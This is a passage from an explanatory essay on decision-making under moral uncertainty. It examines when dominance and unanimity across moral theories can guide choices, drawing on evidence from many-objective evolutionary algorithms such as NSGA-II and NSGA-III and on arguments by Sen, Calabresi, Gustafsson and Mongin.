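| Eat vegetarian | Permissible | Seriously wrong | Permissible, at a small personal cost |

Neither choice dominates the other. Restricting the argument to factory-farmed chickens makes it much stronger, because most people would agree that those chickens' lives are bad. But some people might reasonably think that even those lives are worth living, and any credence in that view prevents dominance.

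Duties to help the poor can also count against vegetarianism. MacAskill and colleagues put the cost of saving a life in a poor country at about $3,200. If a strict vegetarian diet costs $1.53 a week more than the cheapest diet, the difference adds up to that sum over forty years. An agent with some credence in a strong duty to donate then has a third choice, which is to eat the cheapest diet and donate the savings. That choice is permissible if she has the duty but wrong if animals matter and she doesn't have it, so no choice is permissible under every combination of views.

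The same is true of abortion. Some environmentalist views count against having a child, as does the view that the world is overpopulated. Anti-natalists believe that the bad in life outweighs the good and that having a child is almost always wrong. Someone who believes in demanding duties to the poor may object to the time and money that a pregnancy requires. Other theories count a new happy life as a benefit, which is an additional reason against abortion. An agent with any credence in theories on both sides has no dominance argument either way.

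Eating meat or having an abortion may still carry moral risk. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* argues that people should avoid excessive moral risks when they can, and that for vegetarianism, abortion and charitable giving the risks often fall mainly on one side. Judging that they do requires comparing credences and stakes, which goes beyond dominance. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects such arguments altogether because he denies that moral recklessness is wrong in itself.

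Tarsney finds that dominance works better for decisions about how to give to charity. Suppose a philanthropist who gives a million dollars to the local art museum every year considers funding a life-saving health programme in a poor country instead. Both gifts cost her the same, so even egoism gives her no reason to prefer the museum. Tarsney thinks it highly implausible that switching would be wrong, and thinks it might well be obligatory. Yet a theory that gives enough weight to one's own community could favour the museum.

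He also notes that classical utilitarianism makes nearly every choice a matter of obligation, so an agent with any credence in it can't have a dominance argument for an act that doesn't maximize welfare.

### Leaving out implausible theories

The obvious response is to leave out theories too implausible to take seriously. Otherwise, an agent with any credence in the view that people ought to torture babies for fun can't use dominance to rule out doing so. Tarsney accepts the principle that only logical truths and a few others like them deserve complete certainty. Since "torture for fun is no better than refraining" isn't one of them, he concludes that an agent is never completely certain that one option is at least as good as another. Dominance would therefore forbid nothing if it were applied to every theory with more than zero credence.

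The agent could set her credence in such theories to zero. MacAskill and colleagues object to this even for absolutist theories they believe are false, such as one on which lying is wrong no matter what is at stake. Zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change her mind, and they can easily imagine evidence that could. For example, all her intellectual peers might come to accept absolutism after long reflection.

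She could instead keep her small credences but ignore any theory below a cut-off when she checks for dominance. Credences add up to at most 100%, so a cut-off of 5% leaves at most twenty theories. That may still be far too many, since twenty independent theories almost never all rank two options the same way. To guarantee that at most four remain, she would have to ignore every theory with a credence of 20% or less, which would exclude many theories that philosophers defend.

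The cut-off can also determine the result. Suppose an agent who considers only permissibility has 60% credence that animals don't matter, 36% that eating them is wrong and 4% that she ought to buy meat from happy animals. Vegetarianism dominates if her cut-off is 5%, because she ignores the last theory, but not if it is 3%. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and she can't use agreement among the theories to choose the cut-off.

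How she divides up the theories matters too. Suppose her 36% is spread over twelve theories with 3% each, which all condemn eating animals but for different reasons. A cut-off of 5% now removes all twelve, leaving only the view that animals don't matter, and vegetarianism no longer dominates. If she instead keeps her most credible theories until their credences add up to 95%, she includes the theory with 4% before any of the twelve, and it prevents dominance again. To get the original result, she has to group the twelve theories together before applying either cut-off, and that requires a judgement about which of their differences matter.

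Tarsney responds by treating dominance as an approximation to a rule that weighs the theories. The less likely B is to be better than A, the more likely the correct weighing rule, whatever it is, is to favour A. On this account, the agent doesn't need a sharp cut-off, and a theory with 4% credence counts for little and can't block every conclusion. But she does need to weigh the theories, or at least know roughly what the result would be.

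## What happened to search algorithms that ranked by dominance

An agent could compare options by dominance first and use another criterion only when dominance doesn't rank them. Optimization researchers have long built search algorithms this way. The best known is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Tests of NSGA-II with many objectives give some idea of how a two-stage procedure behaves when dominance rarely ranks one option above another.

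### Layers first, isolation second

NSGA-II keeps a population of fixed size, say 100 candidate solutions, and repeats four steps in every generation:

1. To pick each parent, it draws two candidates at random and takes the one that dominates the other. If neither does, it takes the more isolated one.
2. It produces 100 new candidates by combining parents and making small random changes, and pools them with the old 100.
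3. It sorts the 200 candidates into layers. The undominated candidates form the first layer. The second layer contains those that become undominated once the first layer is set aside, and so on.
4. It fills the 100 places in the next population layer by layer. If a layer has more candidates than there are places left, the most isolated ones get in.

The algorithm measures a candidate's isolation by its crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the candidates in a layer by score, takes the gap between the scores of a candidate's two neighbours, and divides that gap by the layer's range of scores on that objective. The crowding distance is the sum of these fractions over all objectives. A candidate at either end of the order on any objective gets an infinite distance. Isolation matters because the algorithm is meant to give a human decision-maker a varied set of trade-offs, and an isolated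 candidate offers one that no other candidate comes close to.

If there are 100 places to fill and the first three layers contain 40, 35 and 50 candidates, the algorithm keeps all of the first two layers and uses crowding distance only to choose 25 candidates from the third. If the first layer contains 180 candidates, it uses crowding distance to choose all 100.

### When the tie-breaker does the selecting

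Purshouse and Fleming compared NSGA-II with a version that breaks ties at random, to find out what the crowding distance contributes. They used DTLZ2, a standard test problem whose Pareto front is known, so they could measure how far the candidates were from it. They ran both versions for 1,000 generations with 3, 6 and 12 objectives. They tested random mutation and recombination of two parents separately, each with 144 combinations of how often and how strongly the algorithm alters its candidates.

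As objectives were added, fewer settings gave good results for either NSGA-II or the version that broke ties at random. With frequent changes and twelve objectives, NSGA-II often finished farther from the front than the random candidates it had started with. The other version never did, but under many settings its candidates ended up in a small part of the front.

In a random population of 100, about 30% of candidates were undominated with three objectives and about 80% with twelve. In both cases the share rose to nearly 100% within a few generations, because the algorithm discards dominated candidates first. Having nearly every candidate in the first, undominated layer is therefore not enough to explain the failure. With three objectives, new candidates dominated their parents fairly often, which pushed the parents into a lower layer. New candidates dominated their parents less often with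 twelve objectives, and many more of them neither dominated their parents nor were dominated by them.

Purshouse and Fleming attribute the drift away from the front to "dominance resistance". A candidate can be terrible on eleven objectives and still be undominated because it is slightly better than the others on the twelfth. It is also likely to be far from the other candidates, so the crowding distance favours it over better candidates that are close together. Dominance can't correct this because it ranks them all equally.

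This evidence is limited because Purshouse and Fleming ran each setting only once and used a single test problem. Even with twelve objectives, some settings brought both versions close to the front with a good spread. The choice of problem matters a great deal. Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*, built 18 types of test problem and compared NSGA-II with four algorithms that search under many different weightings of the objectives. Adding objectives made NSGA-II much worse on only three types, all similar to the DTLZ problems that most earlier studies had used. NSGA-II beat all four other algorithms on nine types, even with ten objectives.

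In the DTLZ problems, the range of achievable scores widens with distance from the Pareto front, so bad candidates can lie farther apart than good ones. This fits Purshouse and Fleming's explanation. When dominance can't separate candidates, the harm a tie-breaker does therefore depends on whether it happens to favour good candidates in that problem.

### Comparisons with random search

If dominance no longer guides the search, an algorithm may do no better than random search. Knowles and Corne (2007), in *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, tested this on NK-landscapes, the bit-string problems described earlier. They measured the fraction of the true Pareto front that each search found. With ten objectives, random search compared favourably with a well-known evolutionary algorithm at a range of correlations between the objectives,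 even though each objective was fairly easy to optimize separately.

The result is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems, because the comparison favors the method that finds the most undominated options. When a large share of all options is undominated, random draws find many different ones.

In *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, Corne and Knowles (2007) ran a larger experiment comparing seven ways to select parents when most candidates are undominated. Four methods ranked the undominated candidates by some further criterion, one chose at random among them, one chose by the sum of the scores, and one chose at random from the whole population. They deliberately left out isolation measures such as the crowding distance.

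Corne and Knowles tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to find a route through 30 cities, where each objective had its own table of distances. The second was to schedule 30 jobs on one machine for several customers, where each objective was the total lateness of one customer's jobs. They used 5, 10, 15 and 20 objectives, with five degrees of conflict or agreement between the objectives. They ran each method 20 times per setting, with a population of 20 over 500 generations. To compare two runs, they measured the share of each run's results that the other run's results matched or dominated. They counted a difference as significant if one method won at least 17 of the 20 comparisons.

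With twenty objectives and the strongest conflict between them, no method beat random selection on the routing task, and three did significantly worse. On the scheduling task, where the objectives generally conflicted more, no method beat random selection under the strongest conflict with either fifteen or twenty objectives. In most other settings, at least one ranking method beat random selection. Corne and Knowles connect the failures to a proof by Teytaud that, under fairly general assumptions, problems with many conflicting objectives quickly become almost as hard for any such algorithm as for random search.

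Two of the seven methods also amount to a test of the filter rule, since one selected at random among undominated candidates and the other selected at random among all candidates. On the routing task, the results were:

| Objectives | Did restricting the choice to undominated candidates help? |
|---|---|
| 5 | Yes, at all five degrees of conflict |
| 10 | Only when the objectives agreed most |
| 15 | No significant difference |
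| 20 | No significant difference |

This is close to what the calculation for unrelated options predicts. Of 20 such options, about 14 are undominated when there are five objectives, and nearly all are undominated when there are ten.

One weakness of the experiment is that its measure of quality also relies on dominance. If results from different runs rarely match or dominate one another, the measure may miss a real difference in quality. Even with twenty objectives, though, it still showed that three methods did worse than random selection.

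### Proofs of where the difficulty starts

These experiments left open whether NSGA-II would work with better settings. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, answered this question with a proof about a very simple problem, OneMinMax. With two objectives, the goal is to maximize both the number of 0s and the number of 1s in a string of bits. With four, the string is split into halves, and the objectives are the numbers of 0s and 1s in each half. Each added 1 replaces a 0, so no string dominates another, just as no option would dominate another for an agent who considers a moral theory and its exact reverse. The algorithm only has to find a string for each possible combination of scores.

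On a benchmark problem with two objectives, NSGA-II quickly finds every possible combination of objective values if its population is about four times the number of combinations. Zheng and Doerr prove that with four or more objectives it needs exponential time and keeps missing a constant fraction of the combinations, even if its population is any fixed multiple of their number. They prove the same for a three-objective version of the problem.

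The cause is the crowding distance. If no candidate dominates another under two objectives, ranking the candidates by one objective gives the reverse of their ranking by the other, so each candidate has the same neighbours on both. With more objectives, a candidate's neighbours on one objective can be far away on the rest. Zheng and Doerr give an example with strings of 400 bits and five candidates:

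| Candidate | 0s in first half | 1s in first half | 0s in second half | 1s in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| D | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

E is the only balanced candidate and is far from the other four, while A and B are nearly identical, as are C and D. On the first objective, E falls between A and B, which differ by only 2 out of a range of 101, so that objective adds 2/101 to E's crowding distance. The other three objectives each add the same amount, for a total of 8/101, or about 0.08. Every other candidate gets at least 0.98 from each objective. NSGA-II would therefore discard E first, even though dropping A or B would lose almost nothing.

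In larger populations, most candidates have a crowding distance of zero. When several candidates have the same score on an objective, only the two at the ends of the group have a gap beside them. For strings of 40 bits and four objectives, there are 441 combinations of scores, and at most 168 candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. The smallest population that Zheng and Doerr tested had 1,764 members, which makes a pool of 3,528 in each generation. At least 3,360 of these tied on both dominance and crowding distance, so the algorithm chose among them at random. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) notes that such random selection is likely in many other problems with three or more objectives.

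In the experiments, coverage rose at first and then stalled. Even a population of 112,896 didn't find all 441 combinations within 1,000 generations. With three objectives, which also give 441 combinations, a population of 7,056 and its offspring covered 291 on average.

A much simpler algorithm, GSEMO, found all 441 combinations in the four-objective problem after testing about 88,000 candidates on average. NSGA-II with its smallest population had tested 1.76 million without finding them all. GSEMO keeps one candidate for every undominated combination of scores, however many there are, so it needs no second criterion to choose among them. Dominance alone is enough in this problem if the algorithm can keep all of these candidates. That isn't true of every problem. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems: Provable Exponential Speedup via Stochastic Population Update* (2025)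 reports that Dang and colleagues have proved that NSGA-II can be exponentially faster than GSEMO.

### Repairs that replace the tie-breaker

NSGA-III, which Deb and Jain published in 2014, sorts candidates into the same layers as NSGA-II but replaces the crowding distance with a grid of reference points, each representing a different balance among the objectives. It rescales the objectives to comparable ranges, assigns each candidate to the reference point with the most similar balance, and fills the remaining places from the points with the fewest survivors so far. A balanced candidate like E would then have its own reference point and no longer compete with A and B.

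*Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (Opris, Dang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with enough reference points and a large enough population, NSGA-III never loses an undominated combination of scores once it has found it. For any fixed even number of objectives, it solves OneMinMax in a number of generations that grows only slightly faster than the length of the string. But if the aim is to find every combination on the Pareto front, the population has to grow with the front, whichever tie-breaker the algorithm uses. For strings of 40 bits, the front has 441 combinations with four objectives, 59,049 with ten and about 9.8 million with twenty.

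Other researchers repaired NSGA-II itself. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) redefines the crowding distance so that a candidate far from all the others always gets a large value. With this change, NSGA-II has the same proven guarantees as NSGA-III for more than two objectives. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) describes another solution by Doerr and colleagues, a simple extra rule for breaking ties. *SPEA2+* (2026) improves the density estimate in SPEA2, an alternative to NSGA-II, with proven guarantees on its running time. However, *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2025) describes the theoretical understanding of NSGA-III as still very limited.

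The two repairs of NSGA-II still sort by dominance first and change only the step that follows. In OneMinMax, no string dominates another, so the whole improvement comes from the second criterion. Sorting by dominance first does no harm, and it can still remove bad candidates in problems that have them, but the algorithm also needs a criterion that doesn't depend on dominance.

Choosing a suitable set of reference points gets harder as objectives multiply. With seven objectives, a regular grid with seven divisions needs 1,716 reference points, and a coarser grid puts them all at the edges, where at least one objective gets no weight. Li, Deb and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Investigations of Reference Point Based Methods*, used a layered grid instead and tested three algorithms on DTLZ problems with 25, 50, 75 and 100 objectives. NSGA-III became much worse as objectives were added, and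 on some problems it hardly reached the Pareto front. MOEA/D, which uses weightings, reached the front, but its solutions were crowded into a narrow part of it. R-NSGA-II, which is designed to find solutions close to target scores that a user specifies, covered the front best, although it had twice the population of the other two.

### From a menu of solutions to a single choice

These algorithms all produce a set of options, which Purshouse and Fleming note may overwhelm a decision-maker with information. A moral agent has to act on only one option, so it loses nothing if its search misses 150 of 441 undominated combinations. In OneMinMax, where no string dominates another, an agent that follows the filter rule could take the first string it thinks of, so the exponential running times don't apply to it. The algorithms' reason for valuing isolated options doesn't apply either, because an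 option isn't morally better for being unlike the others.

The tie-breaker can take over moral choices as it did the search algorithms. Suppose a council has ten unrelated plans and seven unrelated moral theories. It rules out any dominated plans and picks the cheapest of the rest. If cost has nothing to do with the theories' scores, the cheapest of all ten plans has a 94% chance of being undominated and therefore picked, compared with 29% under two theories. The council may see cost as a minor consideration that only decides between morally equal plans, but the remaining plans aren't morally equal. The theories disagree about them, and the cheapest could be terrible under six of the seven.

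More careful designs, such as Kolker and colleagues' planner, share this structure. With many theories, the planner's choices would depend almost entirely on its second step, the comparison of objections, so they would be only as defensible as that comparison.

An agent that has to search for its options may also run into dominance resistance. If it keeps every new policy that nothing on its list dominates, the list can fill up with policies that are slightly better under one theory and terrible under the rest. Without a further criterion, the agent is as likely to act on one of these as on any other policy on the list.

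Some of the repairs would also bring back intertheoretic comparisons. The original crowding distance divides each gap by the range of scores on that objective, and NSGA-III rescales the objectives in a similar way. This mostly affects how evenly spaced an engineer's solutions are, but an agent that acts on the result would be treating the range of each theory's scores as equally important, much as Lockhart proposed. That range depends on which options are on the list. In the flood example, the three plans score 9, 6 and 5 for welfare, so the levee's 3-point lead over voluntary buyouts is three quarters of the range. If someone added a plan to do nothing, with a welfare score of 0, the same lead would be a third of the range.

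## What unanimity still forbids and what it still permits

The filter rule forbids less with each added theory, so a tie-breaker can end up determining an agent's choices. The permission rule instead permits less as theories are added, because each one may count against leaving the default.

Suppose a council has a default plan that ranks exactly at the median under every theory it considers, and someone proposes a random alternative each day. Ten unrelated theories all prefer the proposal to the default once in 1,024 cases, and all prefer the default equally often. If the council compares only these two options, each rule allows the following share of proposals:

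| Theories (m) | Proposals the filter rule allows | Proposals the permission rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | all but 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

With ten theories, a council that follows the permission rule waits nearly three years on average before it can make its first change. The second change will probably take far longer. The new plan ranks higher than the old one under all ten theories, so the average chance that a further proposal dominates it is about one in a million.

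The filter rule forbids almost nothing, so an agent that follows it may do something terrible. Under the permission rule, an agent may instead leave something terrible in place, because almost no remedy satisfies every theory.

### Waste, gratuitous harm and bad decision rules

The filter rule can still forbid some options even when there are many theories. Suppose ten theories disagree about whether the council should build a levee. If the council builds it, the contractor can dump the leftover soil in an empty pit or, at the same cost, on a playground. Some of the theories prefer the pit and the rest are indifferent, so the levee with the pit dominates the levee with the ruined playground. The disagreement about the levee doesn't matter here, because both options include one. For the same reason, the council may not pay two contractors to do the same work if every theory either ranks some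 other use of the money higher or is indifferent.

These prohibitions are narrow. If using the playground saves $20,000, a theory that values what the money could buy may favour using it, and then the harm is no longer gratuitous. Any single theory that favours the playground has the same effect, however implausible the theory is. The rule also can't forbid using the playground if the council never thinks of the pit.

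A rule against options that are worse under every theory is useful, even if such options seem obviously bad, because an agent can end up with one by following a decision rule that looks reasonable, such as My Favourite Theory. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows how this happens.

In a version of his example, an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. She knows that a newly published argument will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. After reading it, she must choose between two options. The partisan option scores 5 under the theory the argument supports and 1 under the other, while the compromise scores 4 under both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will choose the partisan option whichever theory the argument supports.

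If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it. Under that theory, always choosing the partisan option therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The second theory gives the same result, and both give 4 for always choosing the compromise. Her four possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected score under the first theory | Expected score under the second theory | Dominated? |
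|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the partisan option | 3.4 | 3.4 | Yes, by always compromising |
| Choose it only if the argument supports the first theory | 4.6 | 2.8 | No |
| Choose it only if the argument supports the second theory | 2.8 | 4.6 | No |
| Always compromise | 4 | 4 | No |

According to Gustafsson, several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons have the same problem. One is the Borda rule, which gives an option points for each rival it beats under each theory. Another rescales every theory's scores to have the same variance.

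Adding theories makes this mistake worse. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 10% in each of ten theories, and the argument will raise one of them to 20%. The partisan option still scores 5 under that theory and 1 under all the others. Always choosing it now has an expected score of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 under every theory, compared with 4 for the compromise. Ten unrelated theories would almost never agree on which of two random plans is better, but they agree here because a bad decision rule produced one of the plans. This is a good reason to think the filter rule remains a real constraint, at least on how an agent makes decisions.

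The rule is much less useful for choosing among the plans that remain. In the table above, it removes one plan out of four and leaves open whether the agent should compromise or side with one of the theories, which is what she was unsure about.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar criticism of Pareto optimality as a standard for societies. A society where some people live in extreme misery and others in luxury is still Pareto-optimal if nobody can help the miserable without taking from the rich. In the same way, a plan that scores highest under one theory is undominated even if it is the worst plan under all the others. Suppose someone offers the flood council a levee built with forced labour, which scores 9.1 for welfare and 0 for both rights and fairness. The filter rule allows the council to choose either this levee or the ordinary one, which scores 9 for welfare, 2 for rights and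 4 for fairness.

Sen's criticism applies to theories for a slightly different reason. Misery matters because it is bad for the person who suffers it, whereas an option's low score on a theory matters because the theory may be true. A council with a credence of one third in the rights-based theory should think there is a one-third chance that using forced labour is gravely wrong. The filter rule ignores both that probability and how grave the wrong would be, so it is too weak to guide the choices people argue about.

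### The default decides most of what happens

Under the permission rule, two agents with identical beliefs and identical options can be required to do different things because they have different defaults. The flood council has to build the levee if that is its default, and it has to offer voluntary buyouts if those are its default. It may change its plan only if its default is buyouts with fines.

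The rule still lets an agent leave a default that every theory ranks very low. If ten unrelated theories each rank the default at the 10th percentile, a random alternative has a 35% chance of dominating it. The chance falls to 3% if they all rank it at the 30th percentile, and to 0.1% if they all rank it at the median. But if just one theory ranks the default above every alternative, the agent can never leave it, even if the other nine rank it last.

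The outcome of a series of unanimous improvements depends on its starting point, as with the council's divided budget. An agent whose default is already undominated stays there. The permission rule therefore leaves the choice among undominated options to whoever sets the default, and with many theories, nearly all options are undominated.

Moral theories disagree about whether doing nothing is a neutral default. Many duty-based theories treat harming people as worse than failing to help them, while utilitarianism treats inaction as one more option with consequences. An agent who makes inaction her default therefore favors one side of this dispute before comparing any options. It also isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A surgeon halfway through an operation could do nothing by stopping, but her default could also be to finish.

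The agent could use the theories to choose the default, but they would rank defaults differently, just as they rank options differently. She could make the law or her previous instructions the default, which would at least be predictable. That seems sensible for an agent whose judgement nobody trusts yet, but the justification comes from trust and accountability rather than from unanimity.

The legal scholar Calabresi argues in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* that Pareto dominance can't be used to criticize any existing state of society. If a change would help someone and hurt nobody, and everyone knew this, nobody would have a reason to object and people would already have made it. If they haven't, either someone expects to lose or something prevents the change. People may not know about it, may be unable to compensate the losers, or may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

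Economists call such obstacles transaction costs. Calabresi argues that they are as real as the friction in an engine. Both limit what is possible at the moment, so a society that hasn't overcome them is still at its Pareto frontier. This is his answer to the suggestion that society would be better off if only it removed them. He adds that being on the frontier doesn't make a society's current state desirable.

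He counts moral objections as losses, along with lost money. Someone who thinks the winners don't deserve their gains therefore counts as a loser, and her objection alone prevents the change from being a Pareto improvement. The permission rule gives each moral theory a similar veto.

An agent that has followed the permission rule for some time is much like Calabresi's society. It has already made every unanimous improvement it knows about, so the rule gives it no reason to criticize its current position. But it may not have searched very hard for others. By Wendel's theorem, an adjustable policy that nobody has tried to improve can often be improved under many theories at once. Calabresi accepts that it can be worth paying people to look for changes that everyone would welcome, just as it can be worth paying inventors. So most of the useful work for an agent that follows the permission rule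 is finding new options.

### Combining changes into packages

One way to find new options is to combine changes that would fail separately. Suppose the flood council's default is the levee. Switching to voluntary buyouts would lower its welfare score by 3 and raise its scores for rights and fairness. The council is also considering a bypass that requires one compulsory purchase. If the effects simply add up, the illustrative scores are:

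| Change | Welfare | Rights | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the levee with voluntary buyouts | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| Build the bypass | +4 | −2 | −1 |
| Do both | +1 | +4 | +2 |

The permission rule forbids each change by itself but allows the two together. This requires no intertheoretic comparison, because each theory's gain from one change is weighed against that same theory's loss from the other.

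In economics, the usual way to build such a package is to pay the losers. Calabresi discusses the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. If compensation were always possible and cost nothing to arrange, people would agree unanimously to every change that passed the test. When nobody pays the compensation, calling the change an improvement requires comparing the winners' gains with the losers' losses. The council can't use money to compensate for a loss under a moral theory, but it can offset the loss with another change that is an improvement under that theory.

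The number of possible packages doubles with each added proposal. Suppose the council has twenty proposals and ten unrelated theories, and each proposal is as likely to raise a theory's score by a given amount as to lower it by the same amount. Each proposal then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of raising all ten scores, so the expected number that do so among the twenty is only about 0.02. Each package has the same chance, but there are over a million packages, so the expected number that raise all ten scores is about 1,024. Packages that share proposals tend to succeed or fail together, so some lists of proposals will yield many more successful packages than others.

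If the council can also carry out each proposal in part, Wendel's theorem gives a 97% chance that some combination raises all ten scores. With ten proposals, the chance is 50%. So an agent that can combine changes may be able to keep improving on its default long after single changes stop passing.

Packages don't help if one theory opposes every available change, or if a fixed budget means each gain requires a loss elsewhere. They also work poorly with absolute prohibitions. A theory that forbids compulsory purchase whatever the benefits rejects any package that includes the bypass, even one with more voluntary buyouts.

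Compensation can also give a bad default more protection than it deserves. When Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Paying the owners made abolition easier to pass, but it treated them as entitled to the existing situation. An agent that follows the permission rule will give its default the same protection whenever a theory favours it. Several packages may also satisfy the rule, some ranked higher by one theory and some by another, and choosing among them would take something like a bargain between the theories.

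The council also has to adopt a package as a whole. If it first switches to voluntary buyouts and then treats them as the new default, the permission rule forbids the bypass, because building it would now lower the scores for rights and fairness. The council would end up with only the buyouts, the one change that counts as a loss under the utilitarian theory.

### Choosing more than once

The filter rule has a different problem with repeated choices. Suppose an agent has option A, which scores 2 under one theory and 1 under another, written (2, 1). She may swap it for B, which scores (1, 2), because neither option dominates the other. She may then swap B for A′, which scores (1.9, 0.9), for the same reason. After two permitted swaps, she has an option that is worse under both theories than the one she started with.

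Governments can lose money this way without anyone trying to exploit them. A council chooses voluntary buyouts, switches to a levee after an election, pays for the engineering plans, and then goes back to buyouts. Each change is defensible by itself, but the council ends up with its original policy and less money. If each reversal costs something, the council could keep losing money this way indefinitely.

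With ten unrelated theories, nearly any option can serve as the intermediate step B, because the theories disagree about almost every pair. But the last option must also be worse than the first under all ten, which would seldom happen by chance. The danger therefore comes mainly from slightly worse versions of something the agent has already given up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two consistency conditions that choice theorists use to describe this pattern. Contraction consistency requires that an option permissible in a larger set stays permissible when other options are removed. The filter rule satisfies this. Expansion consistency requires that if two options are both permissible in a set, adding more options leaves them either both permissible or both impermissible. The filter rule violates this, because B and A′ are both permissible on their own, but adding A makes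 only A′ impermissible. The encyclopedia notes that incommensurable options typically lead to such violations.

The permission rule avoids the decline as long as the agent makes each option she adopts her new default. Each new default then dominates the previous one, so the last dominates the first. If she gets stuck, she could switch to Ross's looser rule, which allows a change that is better under one theory and not worse under the others, but that rule can lead in a circle when some options are incomparable. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden finds the same fault in Pareto principles worded this way.

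An agent who follows the filter rule can avoid the decline by choosing among whole plans. At the start, she can keep A, swap it for B and stop, or make both swaps. These plans end with scores of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.9, 0.9), so keeping A dominates making both swaps. Gustafsson defends a principle of this kind, which rules out a plan if another available plan has a higher expected score under every theory in which the agent has some credence.

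The difficulty comes after the first swap, when she can no longer keep A and nothing about B and A′ themselves gives her a reason to refuse the second swap. She has to refuse it because of her earlier plan. Planning also requires her to foresee the second offer, or at least have a policy for offers she can't foresee.

Another solution is for the agent to remember the options she has turned down and never accept anything that one of them dominates. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy of this kind for agents with incomplete preferences, who for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. After giving up A, the agent may keep B but may not take A′. She doesn't need to predict future offers.

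This policy also guarantees her a permitted choice, as long as she can always keep what she has. Suppose a new offer C dominates her current option, so she has to accept it. If some option D that she had turned down dominated C, D would also dominate her current option, and the policy would have stopped her from holding that option. She is therefore free to take C.

The policy makes what she may do depend on her history. Someone who never had A may swap B for A′, while she may not, even if the two have the same beliefs and options. This restriction ensures that her choices together don't leave her worse off under every theory, though it can seem irrational because A is gone either way. It also limits her very little when there are many theories. With twelve unrelated theories, a list of 999 random options that she has turned down would exclude only about one in ten new ones. The policy prevents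 the decline but gives her little help in choosing between A and B.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

All of this assumes that an agent should respect unanimous agreement. Philippe Mongin disputed that assumption for societies in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2016. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

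In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group expects and hopes that the bridge will bring in foreign goods and customs that sweep away the old way of life. The other group expects only a little extra convenience and wants the old way of life to survive. Suppose the first group puts the probability of sweeping change at 90%, and scores that change +10 and mere convenience 0. The second puts the probability at 10%, and scores the change −10 and convenience +2. The bridge then has an expected score of 9 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. If both accepted a probability of 50%, the expected scores would be 5 and −4, and the groups would no longer agree.

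The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident. If each is confident of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and their agreement isn't evidence that the war is a good idea.

Mongin argues that an impartial observer needs reasons to favour an option, and that people's preference for it isn't in itself a reason. Under the Pareto principle, the observer can take reasons only from the people whose preferences are being combined. If their reasons conflict, the observer needs a way to decide between them, which the principle doesn't provide.

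He considers limiting the principle to cases where people agree about both probabilities and values, but he doubts that this would be enough. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, see that it is white and put it back, without seeing the other's. Each thinks there is only a 10% probability that the other's ball was also white, and so that the total number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears both estimates can work out that both balls were white, and so should be certain that the number is even, although both people agree that it is probably odd.

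These examples are a serious warning for an agent that relies on human advisers, who may have different evidence and factual beliefs. They are less of a problem for an agent that compares moral theories herself, because she can use the same probabilities for all of them. If she thinks the bridge has a 50% chance of bringing sweeping change, she uses that figure under every theory, so any agreement that depended on different forecasts disappears.

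In Mongin's version without uncertainty, the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" feel the opposite. Each group supports the bridge because it cares more about the effect it likes. The council's package of buyouts and a bypass has the same structure, with unanimous approval for the whole even though the theories disagree about both parts. If Mongin is right, that unanimity gives the council no reason to adopt the package.

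The best reply is that Mongin's observer doesn't have to believe that either group is right, whereas a morally uncertain agent believes that one of her theories is true. Whichever theory that is, it gives her a reason to prefer the package, so she knows that there is a right reason to prefer it even though she doesn't know which one it is.

This reply assumes that her list of theories includes every plausible one. Suppose the cynics score the end of the old way of life +3 and the added convenience −1, while the sentimentalists score them −1 and +3. Both views support the bridge, as does any combination of them with positive weights. But a third theory might score the loss of the old way of life −3 and the convenience +1, and so oppose the bridge. If that theory is true and she has left it out, she will wrongly support the bridge because the other two agree. She can therefore trust agreement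 reached for opposite reasons only as far as she is confident that she hasn't omitted a plausible view.

### Whether unanimity survives doubts about weighing theories

In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen objects to hedging, the practice of weighing moral theories against one another. He gives a counterexample to a family of hedging rules and attributes their failure to the assumption that comparisons between theories are meaningful. Tarsney answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that some theories can be compared on the basis of their content.

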